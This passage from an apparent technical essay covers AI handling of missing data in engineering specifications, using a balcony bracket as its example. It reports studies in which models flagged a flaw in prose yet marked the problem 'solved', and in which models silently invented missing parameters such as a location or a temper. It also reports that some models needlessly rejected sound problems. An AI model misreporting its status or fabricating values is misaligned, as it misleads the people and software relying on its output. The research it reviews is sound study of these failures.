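The person who opens an entry often lacks the authority to close it. Likewise, an AI assistant can open an entry for the missing hole diameter, but only the designer or an issued drawing can close it.

### The fields of the report

A gap report for software needs the same information, divided into fields that a program can check.

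| Field | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The exact value, with its unit | "Diameter missing" could refer to the bolt or the hole |
| Status | One entry from a fixed list, such as supplied, missing or assumed | Software has to interpret prose |
| Kind of gap | Not found, contradictory, superseded and so on | Someone hunts for a document when two documents conflict |
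| Sources searched | Each document or collection, with its revision or date | "Not found" could mean that nobody looked |
| Affected results | The calculations and entries that use the value | A serious gap looks the same as a trivial one |
| Who can supply it | A person, document or authority | The gap stays open |
| Declared assumption | The assumed value and the reason for it | A guess passes for a specified value |

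Two of the bracket's gaps might look like this:

```json
{
  "gaps": [
    {
      "item": "bolt hole diameter (mm)",
      "status": "missing",
      "kind": "not_found",
      "sources_searched": ["request, 5 Dec", "project drawings, 5 Dec"],
      "affects": ["edge clearance", "strength check", "fit with post"],
      "can_supply": "guard designer",
      "assumption": null,
      "value": null
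    },
    {
      "item": "temper of 6061 aluminium",
      "status": "assumed",
      "kind": "not_found",
      "sources_searched": ["request, 5 Dec", "project drawings, 5 Dec"],
      "affects": ["strength check", "material order"],
      "can_supply": "guard designer",
      "assumption": {"value": "T6", "reason": "common choice"},
      "value": null
    }
  ]
}
```

The assumed temper appears inside "assumption", while "value" stays null (empty), so a program that reads only "value" gets nothing instead of T6. Both entries use "not_found" because the assistant can establish only that it didn't find the information. The designer may know the hole diameter and have left it out, or may not have chosen a bolt yet.

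The example leaves out the deadline and next action that NASA recommends for a TBR. A project that tracks its gaps over several weeks would need both.

The assistant also has to find all the gaps, and models often stop after the first. Liu and colleagues prompt the model to work backwards from the goal. It lists everything the goal requires, checks whether the request supplies each item or allows the model to infer it, and reports the rest as missing. If A is the available information, M the missing information and G the goal, then M should be the smallest set for which

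A ∪ M ⊢ G.

In words, the available and missing information together must be enough to derive the goal.

Suppose the goal is to check whether the bracket is strong enough. The assistant needs the metal's yield strength and the highest stress in the bracket. The yield strength depends on the alloy and the thickness, which the designer gave, and on the temper, which is missing. The stress depends partly on the guard height and the hole diameter, which are also missing. Working backwards from the goal identifies these three gaps and what to enter under "affects" for each.

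On the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, this method raised GPT-5's detection of incomplete problems from 62% to 77% and its accuracy on complete problems from 94% to 98%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 39 incomplete problems, which would make the first gain six problems. GPT-3.5, a much older model, improved from 21% to 59% on incomplete problems but fell from 81% to 76% on complete ones, so it wrongly flagged more complete problems as incomplete.

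### Required numbers and bare nulls

A report like this works only if the form lets the model leave a value out, and many forms don't. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the company enforces a schema through constrained decoding. In this technique, the software rules out every token that would break the schema and makes the model choose from the rest. If S is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token t is

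P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(s), summed over every s in S.

Suppose a model is filling in a hole diameter and, with no restriction on its answer, would write "not given" with probability 0.70, 14 with probability 0.12, 12 with 0.10 and 13 with 0.08. (For simplicity, each answer is one token.) If the schema requires a number, the software removes "not given" and divides the other probabilities by 0.30. The model now writes 14 with probability 0.40, 12 with 0.33 and 13 with 0.27. The schema has turned a likely report of a gap into a diameter, and the output doesn't show that this happened.

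According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and when the prompt has too little context, the model answers mainly from its training data. Google's fields are optional by default. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* requires developers to mark every field as required, but they can make a field effectively optional by allowing null. OpenAI also warns that a model may hallucinate to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in that case.

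A developer can also make a field required by accident. When a Java program derives the schema from its own data classes, Anthropic's software marks every property as required and ignores the setting that would normally make one optional. A developer who thinks the temper field is optional may therefore be requiring it.

Tool calls put the same pressure on a model, because a tool usually needs certain inputs before it will run. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude might call the tool with "New York, NY". Anthropic says that its Opus models are much more likely to notice the missing location and ask for it, while Sonnet models may ask or may infer a reasonable value. Anthropic's *Define tools* also warns that the small Haiku models may infer missing parameters. An assistant looking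 up the strength of 6061 aluminium could likewise invent a missing temper.

Stricter format checks wouldn't catch the invented location, because "New York, NY" is a valid entry in a real field, just as "T6" would be on a list of tempers. The remedies for invented parameters in Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* cover only parameters that aren't in the schema and values that aren't on the permitted list. The permitted list therefore needs an entry such as "not_given".

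Allowing null is much better than requiring a number. Google recommends it to reduce hallucinations, and gives an example in which a model converts a written weather forecast into a table. The forecast leaves out the wind speed for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and the model returns null for all three.

However, a bare null doesn't show why the value is missing. The same forecast also leaves out the humidity on three days, and because that field is optional, the output for those days has no humidity entry. The wind speed and humidity are missing for the same reason, but a program receives a null for wind speed and nothing for humidity because only the wind speed field is required.

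A null hole diameter could mean that the assistant searched every drawing and found nothing, that it never looked, or that the plate has no hole. A CAD script might assume there is no hole and produce a solid plate. Programs also often replace nulls with defaults, which would put an invented diameter into the design after the model had correctly left it out. The other fields in the gap report are meant to prevent both mistakes.

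The order of the fields may also matter. OpenAI and Google both let developers control the order in which the model fills them in. A model that has already written "missing" and listed the sources it searched is probably more likely to write null than one that has to start with the value. The bracket example therefore puts "value" last, though developers should test whether this helps on their own forms.

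If an OpenAI model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal appears in a field separate from ordinary output, so a program can detect it without interpreting prose. That field covers only safety refusals, so developers have to add their own for missing data.

### When the status contradicts the warning

A model can explain a problem clearly and still fill in the form as if nothing were wrong. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was sound and the other differed only in a single number or statement that made the situation impossible. For example, a beam carried a load that would already have made it collapse, and a turbine disk spun faster than the speed at which it would burst. Two independent numerical methods had to agree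 on every answer to one part in a million.

Each reply had to end with a short structured record whose status was either "solved" or "cannot_solve". The prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang counted a flawed problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot_solve" or withheld a required answer.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Of three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 27, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28 and Opus 5 rejected 23, so together they missed 12 out of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved".

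One problem described a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads would lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem gave a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Fable 5.1 pointed out that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, then solved the problem correctly without it and gave the status as "solved".

A program that read only the status would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply. In five of the 11 replies, the warning appeared only in the prose. In the other six, the model also put it in the record's "reason" field, which a program could at least check for text.

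The model assumed that the gauge reading was the wrong piece of information and corrected it. This was sensible, and an experienced engineer might have done the same, but the status "solved" did not show that the model had made an assumption. The form had no status for a problem solved after changing an input.

The status "cannot_solve" was ambiguous too. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 sound problems and 10 flawed ones, each time only because they were hard to calculate by hand. A program that read only the status could not distinguish these rejections from those that identified a real flaw. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

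Yang and Wang then changed the status field for four Claude models, replacing "cannot_solve" with "flawed" and asking for a type of defect, such as missing or contradictory data, and a one-sentence reason. The prompt still did not tell the models to check for flaws. The researchers ran the old and new forms over the same period.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, old form → new | Sound problems solved, old form → new | Pairs with both right, old form → new |
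|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejections rose significantly for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. The new form may have prompted the models to check the problem and also given them a better way to report the result. When Opus 4.8 missed flawed problems in an earlier run, it usually hadn't stated the flaw. With the new form, it rejected all 30 flawed problems.

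However, three of the four models solved fewer sound problems with the new form. Opus 4.8 solved five fewer but wrongly rejected only two, and Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer without rejecting any, so most of the drop came from wrong or unfinished answers rather than false alarms. Sonnet 5.5 did not benefit overall, since the number of pairs it got completely right fell from 26 to 25.

An instruction to check the problem first might work about as well as a new form. In a smaller test on nine of the pairs, five Claude models rejected 18 of 45 flawed problems with the original prompt and form, 43 with only the instruction added, 43 with only the new form, and 44 with both. Yang and Wang ran these versions at different times, so the test can't show which change has the larger effect.

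### How far the study applies to missing data

The 30 main pairs test impossible rather than missing information. An impossible gauge reading contradicts the model's own calculation, so a model that does the calculation has a good chance of noticing the problem, whereas a missing hole diameter produces no such contradiction.

Yang and Wang also used 20 pairs of simpler problems with five types of flaw, including missing data. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 23 of 60 flawed problems in this set, a much higher rate than on the main set, and stated the flaw in only 11 of those 23 replies. The seven models that were best at solving the main problems had 43 misses on the simpler set, and in 25 of these they neither checked nor mentioned the flaw. This happened in none of their 13 misses on the main set. The totals combine all five types of flaw, so they don't give a rate for missing data,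 but they suggest that the main results are too optimistic for gaps like those in the bracket specification.

The comparison of the two forms without the checking instruction covers only Anthropic's models. Yang and Wang tested the new form with the checking instruction on all 14 models, but only on nine pairs of problems. Every model that had missed a flaw rejected more of the flawed problems, but five models raised more false alarms. The number of pairs in which GPT-5.5 got both problems right fell from seven to four.

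Opus 5 was also inconsistent. With the original form, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 when the researchers retested it about a day later. They could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results normally vary that much. Comparing 12 with 30 is fair because the researchers ran the two forms side by side, but compared with the model's best earlier run, the improvement would be from 29 to 30.

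AI models, not human experts, judged whether each reply stated the flaw. Numerical checks supported their judgement that 11 replies had answered a corrected problem. Nobody classified the replies from the second round of tests, so it isn't known whether Opus 5 stated the flaws it failed to reject there. All the problems were plain text, without drawings or tools.

Even with these limits, the 11 replies show that a reply can contain a warning in its prose and a status that contradicts it. If software decides what to do next, the warning has to be in the field that the software reads, and the permitted entries have to include one that fits, such as "missing" or "assumed" in the bracket example. A person still needs the written reason to judge whether the model has found a real gap. Yang and Wang recommend testing a form on both sound and flawed problems whenever the form, the model or the service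 changes, because a form that catches more flaws can also make the answers worse.

The same reasoning probably applies to results that depend on a gap, although the study did not test this. Suppose the assistant assumes T6, calculates that the bracket is strong enough and reports "pass", but the gap report is in a separate file. A program that reads only the strength check would treat the bracket as safe. The result therefore needs a status that includes the assumption, such as "pass, if temper is T6".

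## When to ask, when to assume openly and when to stop

Once the assistant has listed the information missing for the bracket, it has to decide what to do about each gap. It can ask the designer, assume a value and label it as an assumption, or stop work on whatever depends on the gap.

Asking is the only option that can supply the right value, provided the designer knows it. A declared assumption lets the rest of the work continue until someone confirms the value. Stopping gets nothing done, but it prevents harm when nobody can answer in time and a wrong value would end up in the finished guard.

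### Gaps that make no difference

Some gaps don't require the system to ask, assume openly or stop. The test for derived values also applies to results, so a gap matters only if some admissible value (one that the known facts still allow) would change the result.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, call a judgment determinable when the missing information cannot change it. They study medical scoring systems, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals still possible and T is the threshold, the judgment is determinable when

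S_min ≥ T or S_max < T.

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so a doctor can classify the risk as high without knowing anything else on the list.

The same test works for the bracket. The table uses typical yield strengths for 6061 as an illustration, but a real check would need specified minimums.

| Required strength | Soft (55 MPa) | T4 (145 MPa) | T6 (276 MPa) | Does the temper matter? |
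|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MPa | Passes | Passes | Passes | No |
| 60 MPa | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| 300 MPa | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |

If the bracket needs 60 MPa, someone has to establish the temper, but if it needs 50 MPa, the assistant can report a pass without asking. The temper should stay in the gap report either way, because the material order still depends on it.

The test's result depends on which values count as admissible. If the assistant leaves out the soft temper because designers rarely choose it for brackets, the 60 MPa check also looks determinable. Models often make this mistake. When Watanabe and colleagues had eight models reason step by step, 102 of the 125 wrong answers came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item.

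Ordinary software can avoid the mistake by running the strength check for every combination of allowed values. Three tempers, three hole diameters and two guard heights require only 18 checks.

### What a question is worth

When a gap does matter, the assistant can compare the cost of asking with the cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the assumed value is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. Assuming costs p × L on average. If the designer's answer is reliable, asking pays when

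c < p × L.

If the answer has a chance p′ of being wrong, the right-hand side becomes (p − p′) × L. For example, a designer who hasn't chosen a bolt yet may guess the hole diameter no more accurately than the assistant, in which case asking has no benefit.

Suppose T6 has a 5% chance of being the wrong temper and asking the designer costs $20 of their time. The figures in this table are invented.

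| Situation | Loss if T6 is wrong | Average cost of assuming T6 | Cost of the alternative | Cheaper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimate | $100 | $5 | $20 to ask | Assume openly |
| Ordering the brackets | $4,000 | $200 | $20 to ask | Ask |
| Ordering, designer away for a day | $4,000 | $200 | $1,500 to wait | Assume openly |
| Installing the guard, designer away for a day | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,500 to wait | Stop |

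ProCAD's reward weighs questions against errors in a similar way.

The idea of estimating what an answer is worth before asking for it dates from the 1960s, when decision theorists called it the value of information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a system called REVOIR. The system lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once.

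In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a system that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. However, language models played the users, and real people may answer less helpfully.

REVOIR also asked less when users could correct its answer afterwards. Asking less makes sense for a draft specification, which the designer can change in seconds, but not when a machinist may drill the plate before anyone corrects the error.

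### Where the rule breaks down

The 5% in the example is made up, and an assistant would usually have to make up its own figure. It may know how often published specifications require T6, but not how often this designer does. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. If asking costs $20 and a wrong assumption would cost $4,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.5%, and few assistants could claim to be 99.5% sure of an unstated temper. The confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for test scores requires a similar estimate.

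A more serious problem is that the person who saves money by not asking may not bear the loss. The designer saves $20, but a resident could be hurt if the guard fails. In REVOIR, the assistant shares the user's reward and the user can set the costs, so harm to a resident counts only if somebody has included it. A firm can set the loss itself, or it can forbid assumptions about certain items, always including approvals, whatever the result of the calculation.

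The rule also treats each question separately, while designers may have questions from several assistants at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that put their questions to the same person. Each agent can search the records for its missing item, ask, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. The model separately penalises interrupting the person, the time spent answering, and delay.

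Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. If r is the chance that the records contain the item and α is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, the next search after k failures succeeds with probability

q(k) = rα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − r + r(1 − α)ᵏ].

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the project files contain the bracket's hole diameter, and each search would find it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 14% chance.

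An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. The assistant could ask for the bolt diameter straight away and draw the outline of the plate while it waits. If it then finds the diameter in the files, it can withdraw the question.

Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal. Their policy, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, cost 18 to 31% less on average than three standard rules in 864 simulated cases. It still needs the probabilities as inputs and assumes that every answer is correct.

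### Assuming openly or stopping

Researchers and engineers disagree about what an assistant should do when it can't ask. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models with a fixed reward for each kind of response to an incomplete problem. In one problem, a student answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29, and the reader has to work out how many answers were right. The original version gives 5 points for a right answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one, but the incomplete version omits both numbers. The sample responses below are illustrations.

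| Response | Reward | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1.0 | "How many points does each right or wrong answer carry?" |
| Give a conditional answer | 0.6 | "(29 + 10b)/(a + b), if a right answer earns a and a wrong one loses b" |
| Abstain | 0.3 | "The problem doesn't give enough information" |
| Assume openly | −0.3 | "Assuming 5 points and −2 points, seven" |
| Invent silently | −1.0 | "Seven" |

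Under Tong and colleagues' rewards, a model that invents the missing numbers gets the lowest reward even if it arrives at seven, the answer to the original problem. That fits the definition of fabrication used here. The penalty for an open assumption is harder to accept. NASA advises engineers to replace a bare "to be determined" with a marked best estimate where they can, but that estimate would score worse than a refusal under these rewards.

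The penalty is reasonable because an assumption gives a definite answer to a question that nobody asked, and the label marking it as an assumption can easily get lost. In Yang and Wang's tests, models stated a flaw, corrected it and still reported the original problem as "solved". A model rewarded for assuming may also stop looking for the real value.

But contest problems make assumptions look less useful than they are in engineering. An answer based on invented contest scoring is useless, whereas a designer can do a lot of useful work on a bracket provisionally assumed to be T6. The rewards also ignore the time and effort a question takes, so asking about a trivial gap scores as well as asking about a critical one.

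A conditional answer often avoids the choice between asking and assuming. "Strong enough if the yield strength is at least 60 MPa" is true whatever the temper is, and the designer can use it immediately. Conditional answers become unwieldy when the temper, hole diameter and guard height are all missing, and a CAD script needs a single value for the diameter.

In engineering, stating an assumption and continuing seems better than stopping if the work is easy to undo and a named person will confirm the assumed value before anyone relies on it. If either condition fails, the assistant should stop the work that depends on the missing value, but it can usually continue with the rest.

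### Whether models know what to ask

Asking works only if the model asks about the right things. Huang and colleagues tested this on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For each structured problem, they worked out the smallest number of missing facts that would determine the answer.

In the logic problems, models first had to say how many facts they needed. They chose "zero" less than 1% of the time, but being asked this suggested that something might be missing. When two facts were missing, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.

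The models then had to choose the facts they needed. When two facts were missing, no model chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time, and when three were missing, none exceeded 20%. Telling the models how many to choose helped only modestly. Even one unnecessary choice counted as a failure. The models could solve the logic problems when they received all the missing facts, so reasoning from complete information wasn't their main difficulty.

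A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, conversations where the first question was off target but the second was on target ended with enough information almost as often as those where the first was on target (a gap of less than 5 percentage points). Stopping too early was a bigger problem. ProCAD similarly tended to miss the second flaw in a description.

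The order of questions mattered in medical problems, where one finding determines which test comes next. Models gave more accurate final answers when they asked in the right order, even in conversations that covered all the necessary facts. For the bracket, the assistant should ask which bolt the designer has chosen before asking about the hole's clearance.

Huang and colleagues treated every question as equally burdensome, and most of the models they used are at least a generation old. Newer models may choose better questions, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model ask more. In the REVOIR tests, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort.

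### Judging what is missing or counting what is there

A model that appears to recognise complete requests may only be responding to how much information they contain. It would then misjudge a short request that includes the one decisive fact, or a long one that omits it.

In *ClinDet-Bench*, the eight models got 93 to 100% of complete cases right with a plain prompt. They got 80 to 100% right when items were missing but the judgment was still determinable. When the judgment was not determinable, they correctly chose "unable to determine" in only 11 to 64% of cases. The researchers tested each model only on scoring systems it could explain correctly, so ignorance of the rules did not cause these errors.

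All eight models did better on the undeterminable cases when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged caution. Only two did worse on determinable cases with this prompt than with the plain one, although Watanabe and colleagues describe needless abstention as a trade-off. The trade-off was severe for Llama 4 Maverick, whose score rose from 64 to 86% on undeterminable cases but fell from 81 to 62% on determinable ones.

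These cases couldn't show whether models were counting facts, because the undeterminable ones usually also contained fewer facts. In a later experiment, *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), the same team separated determinability from how many facts a case contained. Models had to pick the determinable case from two with the same number of missing items. The researchers then added a relevant fact to one case without changing whether it was determinable. In other versions, they added an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The experiment used 1,080 pairs, including all variations.

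The table gives error rates with reasoning switched on, at the highest setting tested. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Original pairs | Relevant fact added to the undeterminable case | Irrelevant text added to the undeterminable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0% | 24.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
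| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.0% | 29.2% | 19.2% |

The models were right most of the time, so they were doing more than counting. But adding a relevant fact made an undeterminable case look determinable, while irrelevant text usually had a much smaller effect. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, the overall bias towards the case with the added fact was too small to distinguish from chance. The model may have little of this bias, or the test may have been too easy to reveal it.

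A strength check resembles a medical score because both compare a number with a threshold. An assistant might therefore trust a bracket specification with eleven of twelve fields filled in, even if the missing one is the temper. The medical result makes this a reasonable concern, but its error rates won't apply to engineering. The medical cases averaged only 41 tokens, and the prompt named a scoring system with a fixed list of items, whereas an engineering assistant often has to work out which items it needs. The experiment also used forced choices between two cases, while an engineering assistant normally judges one request at a time.

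Watanabe and colleagues deliberately gave the models no procedure for making the judgment. Earlier work found that examples of the procedure improved accuracy, so an engineering firm should supply a procedure or use software to run the check for every admissible value.

### Training models on missing premises

Several groups have trained models to handle missing information better, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

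Tong and colleagues began with ordinary mathematics problems. A language model split each problem into background, conditions and question, and drew a graph of the steps from the conditions to the answer. It then picked a condition on that path and removed or weakened it, for example by deleting a number or making a relationship vague. After the problem was rewritten to read naturally, an automatic filter checked that the answer could no longer be determined. On 556 test problems, the filter agreed with human experts 93% of the time.

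This produced 120,000 incomplete problems. In the main experiments, about 30% of the training problems were incomplete. A classifier sorted the model's responses to the incomplete problems into the five kinds in the reward table. The model earned a reward for answering complete problems correctly.

On a separate benchmark of 274 incomplete problems, silently inventing the missing information scores 0, openly assuming it 25, abstaining 50, answering conditionally 75 and asking a question 100. Qwen3-8B averaged 8.7 after ordinary training on complete problems and 51.7 after the new training. The gain is large, but a model that always abstained would score 50, and a version trained only to say "I don't know" scored 48.7. The model asked more questions and gave more conditional answers as the new training went on, but its average score does not show that it usually asks.

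Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, trained models in a conversation instead. They made incomplete problems by deleting one sentence containing a number from each, and kept the problems that another model judged unsolvable. Half of the training problems were incomplete. If the model attempted one of these, it received no reward for that attempt and got a message to try again. If it replied "insufficient information", the software supplied the deleted sentence and let it continue.

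For an incomplete problem, the reward was

R = 0.3 × D × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 × A,

where n is the number of turns before the model reports the gap, D is the basic reward for reporting it, and A is the reward for the right final answer. If D and A are both 1, a model that reports the gap at once and then solves the problem earns 1.0. One that first makes an unsupported attempt earns 0.85. On a complete problem, an unnecessary request for information costs 2 points, which discourages the model from reporting gaps everywhere.

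Training raised the share of gaps detected by the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 4.6% to 90.8%, and the share of problems it eventually solved from 1.8% to 61.6%. Telling the model that information might be missing, without any training, raised detection to 45.7%. For the next model up, with 3 billion parameters, detection reached 81.5% with the instruction alone and 88.0% with training, so training may add less for more capable models.

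Qiu and colleagues also tested users who replied "I don't know" or "Don't ask me". The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model handled 86.7% of these cases correctly, compared with 62.5% before training. This ability is useful in engineering, where the designer may not have decided yet. However, the model only had to report that something was missing, and the software then supplied the right sentence, whereas a real designer would need to know what to look for. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for naming the correct missing item, since a refusal can point to the wrong one.

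*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* addresses models' tendency to answer even after identifying that information is missing. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. In a comparison experiment, people spent no longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

The method, called SURE, penalises reasoning after the gap first appears. If the reasoning has n sentences and the k-th is the first to identify missing information, the reward is

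R = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model's fifth sentence identifies the missing temper. Abstaining after the sixth sentence scores about 0.92, abstaining after the 20th scores 0.625, and guessing after the 20th scores 0.125. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable.

Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SURE increased abstention on unanswerable questions by 17.5 percentage points, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 14.7%). It also shortened reasoning by 44%. A reward for accuracy alone improved abstention too, so SURE's clearest advantage over it is efficiency.

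### Gains on incomplete problems and losses on complete ones

Training a model to notice gaps could make it worse at ordinary work. The results for the three methods seem to conflict on this. In the table, GSM8K is a standard set of school word problems.

| Method and model | Incomplete problems | Complete problems | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Behaviour score 8.7 → 51.7 | GSM8K 93.9% → 91.5% | Same model trained only on complete problems |
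| Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gaps detected 4.6% → 90.8% | GSM8K 52.0% → 69.7% | Same model before this training |
| SURE, average of four models | Abstention up 17.5 points | Accuracy down 3 points | Same models before this training |

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Qiu and colleagues included complete problems in their model's training, so some of its improvement is probably ordinary progress in mathematics. Tong and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the same complete problems, which better tests how much the incomplete ones reduce accuracy. Their model also improved on GSM8K relative to its own starting point, from 83.7 to 91.5%.

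How much accuracy a model loses on complete problems depends on the share of incomplete problems in its training. In a shorter training run, Tong and colleagues raised that share from 30% to 50%. The behaviour score rose from 43.8 to 53.2, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.1%. But *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* reports slightly better results on difficult mathematics, along with shorter answers, after training on missing premises. A small loss on complete problems therefore seems avoidable, though nobody has measured it on engineering work.

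Most of the incomplete problems in this research are school or competition mathematics problems with a premise removed. The exceptions include general questions in SURE's training data and a question about a financial table in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), where the user forgot to name the year. Qiu and colleagues' models also improved on general-knowledge and common-sense questions with information removed. A missing number in a word problem has one right value, and the rest of the problem fits into a paragraph. But the bracket's missing diameter may be on another drawing, or the designer may not have chosen it.

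The mathematics data also lacks problems where the missing information doesn't affect the answer. Tong and colleagues built their incomplete problems by deleting information and checking that the answer could no longer be determined, as did Qiu and colleagues. A model trained on these problems could learn to ask a question whenever a number is missing, which is close to the counting shortcut in the medical study.

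Training data for engineering could include two versions of the same bracket request, one with a required strength of 50 MPa and the other with 60 MPa, and reward asking about the temper only in the second. *AgentAbstain* (2026) already tests agents on similar pairs, where the agent should act in one case and hold back in the other.

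## Software that refuses values without a source

Even a model trained on requests with missing premises will sometimes write "T6" when the request gives no temper. A firm can also change the software around the model to keep an invented temper out of the finished specification. In this design, the model may propose the wording, but every value must come from a source that the software can open.

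*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of AI-written code for construction safety, recommends this kind of arrangement. The model picks the inputs out of the user's request and flags any it can't find. A separate program, which experts have already audited, does the calculation only when it has every required input. If one is missing, the user gets the request back with that input named.

The rule against values without a source works best when code enforces it. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that puts similar rules in the model's prompt. The model must clarify ambiguous wording instead of guessing and combine several missing parameters into one question. A prompt makes guessing less likely, but on its own it can't stop a guess from reaching the calculation.

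### From a list of values to a released document

The process starts with a list of the values the document needs. An engineer should write this list once for each type of document, because if the model writes it and omits a material's temper, no later step will check for it.

The software then looks up each value in its authoritative source. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a strict version of this step for checking figures in AI-written financial claims against company filings. Once the system has identified the right entry in a filing, it normally replaces the figure the model extracted with the filed value. Similarly, if the model misreads a hole as 41 mm and the drawing's data gives 14 mm, the software enters 14 mm in the specification.

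Next, the software binds the number to its unit, edition and location. A record for the bracket's bolt hole might look like this:

```json
{
  "item": "bolt hole diameter, guard bracket",
  "value": 14,
  "unit": "mm",
  "origin": "explicit",
  "source": "drawing A-102",
  "revision": "C",
  "location": "detail 3",
  "quote": "2 HOLES DIA 14"
}
```

These have to be separate fields that software can check. A model can invent a citation in a sentence as easily as it can invent a number, which is why *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends structured source data over text annotations.

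The "origin" field records how somebody arrived at the value. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) describes a building-model format that marks a wall's height of 3,000 mm as explicit if the model's author wrote it and as a default if the author left it out, even though the wall is identical. *A property-registry contract for retrieve-or-refuse thermal-mechanical lattice search* (2026) labels each material property as solved (computed by simulation), taken from a handbook or estimated, and forbids presenting an estimate with the authority of a simulation.

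Ordinary code then checks the record against the source. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model supply a word-for-word quotation for each number in a financial answer. Code checks that the quotation appears in the evidence and contains the number, and discards the quotation if either check fails. If that leaves the number without support, the system abstains. With these checks and others on dates, units and formulas, 76.7% of the accepted claims in one set of answers were correct, compared with 56.4% when a language model judged the claims, but the system abstained more often. Guan and colleagues also warn that a genuine quotation doesn't guarantee that the model attached the right period or unit to it.

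The last step joins the values to the model's wording. The model writes a sentence with placeholders, such as

```
Drill two {hole_diameter} holes in the {plate_material} plate.
```

and the software fills them from the records. If a value that could change a result has no record, the software blocks release and returns a gap report.

The original request for the balcony bracket fails on every value. The right-hand column uses invented details to show what might happen after the designer replies.

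| Value needed | Lookup on the original request | Lookup after the designer replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt hole diameter | No drawing shows the hole | 14 mm, drawing A-102, revision C |
| Temper of the plate | Not stated anywhere | T6, material specification and mill certificate |
| Minimum yield strength | Can't search without the temper | Minimum for 8 mm T6 plate, from the current standard |
| Guard height | Can't search without the place, edition and building type | 42 inches, Washington building code, four-storey apartment building |
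| Anchor approval | Can't search without a model name | Evaluation report found, building department's acceptance not found |

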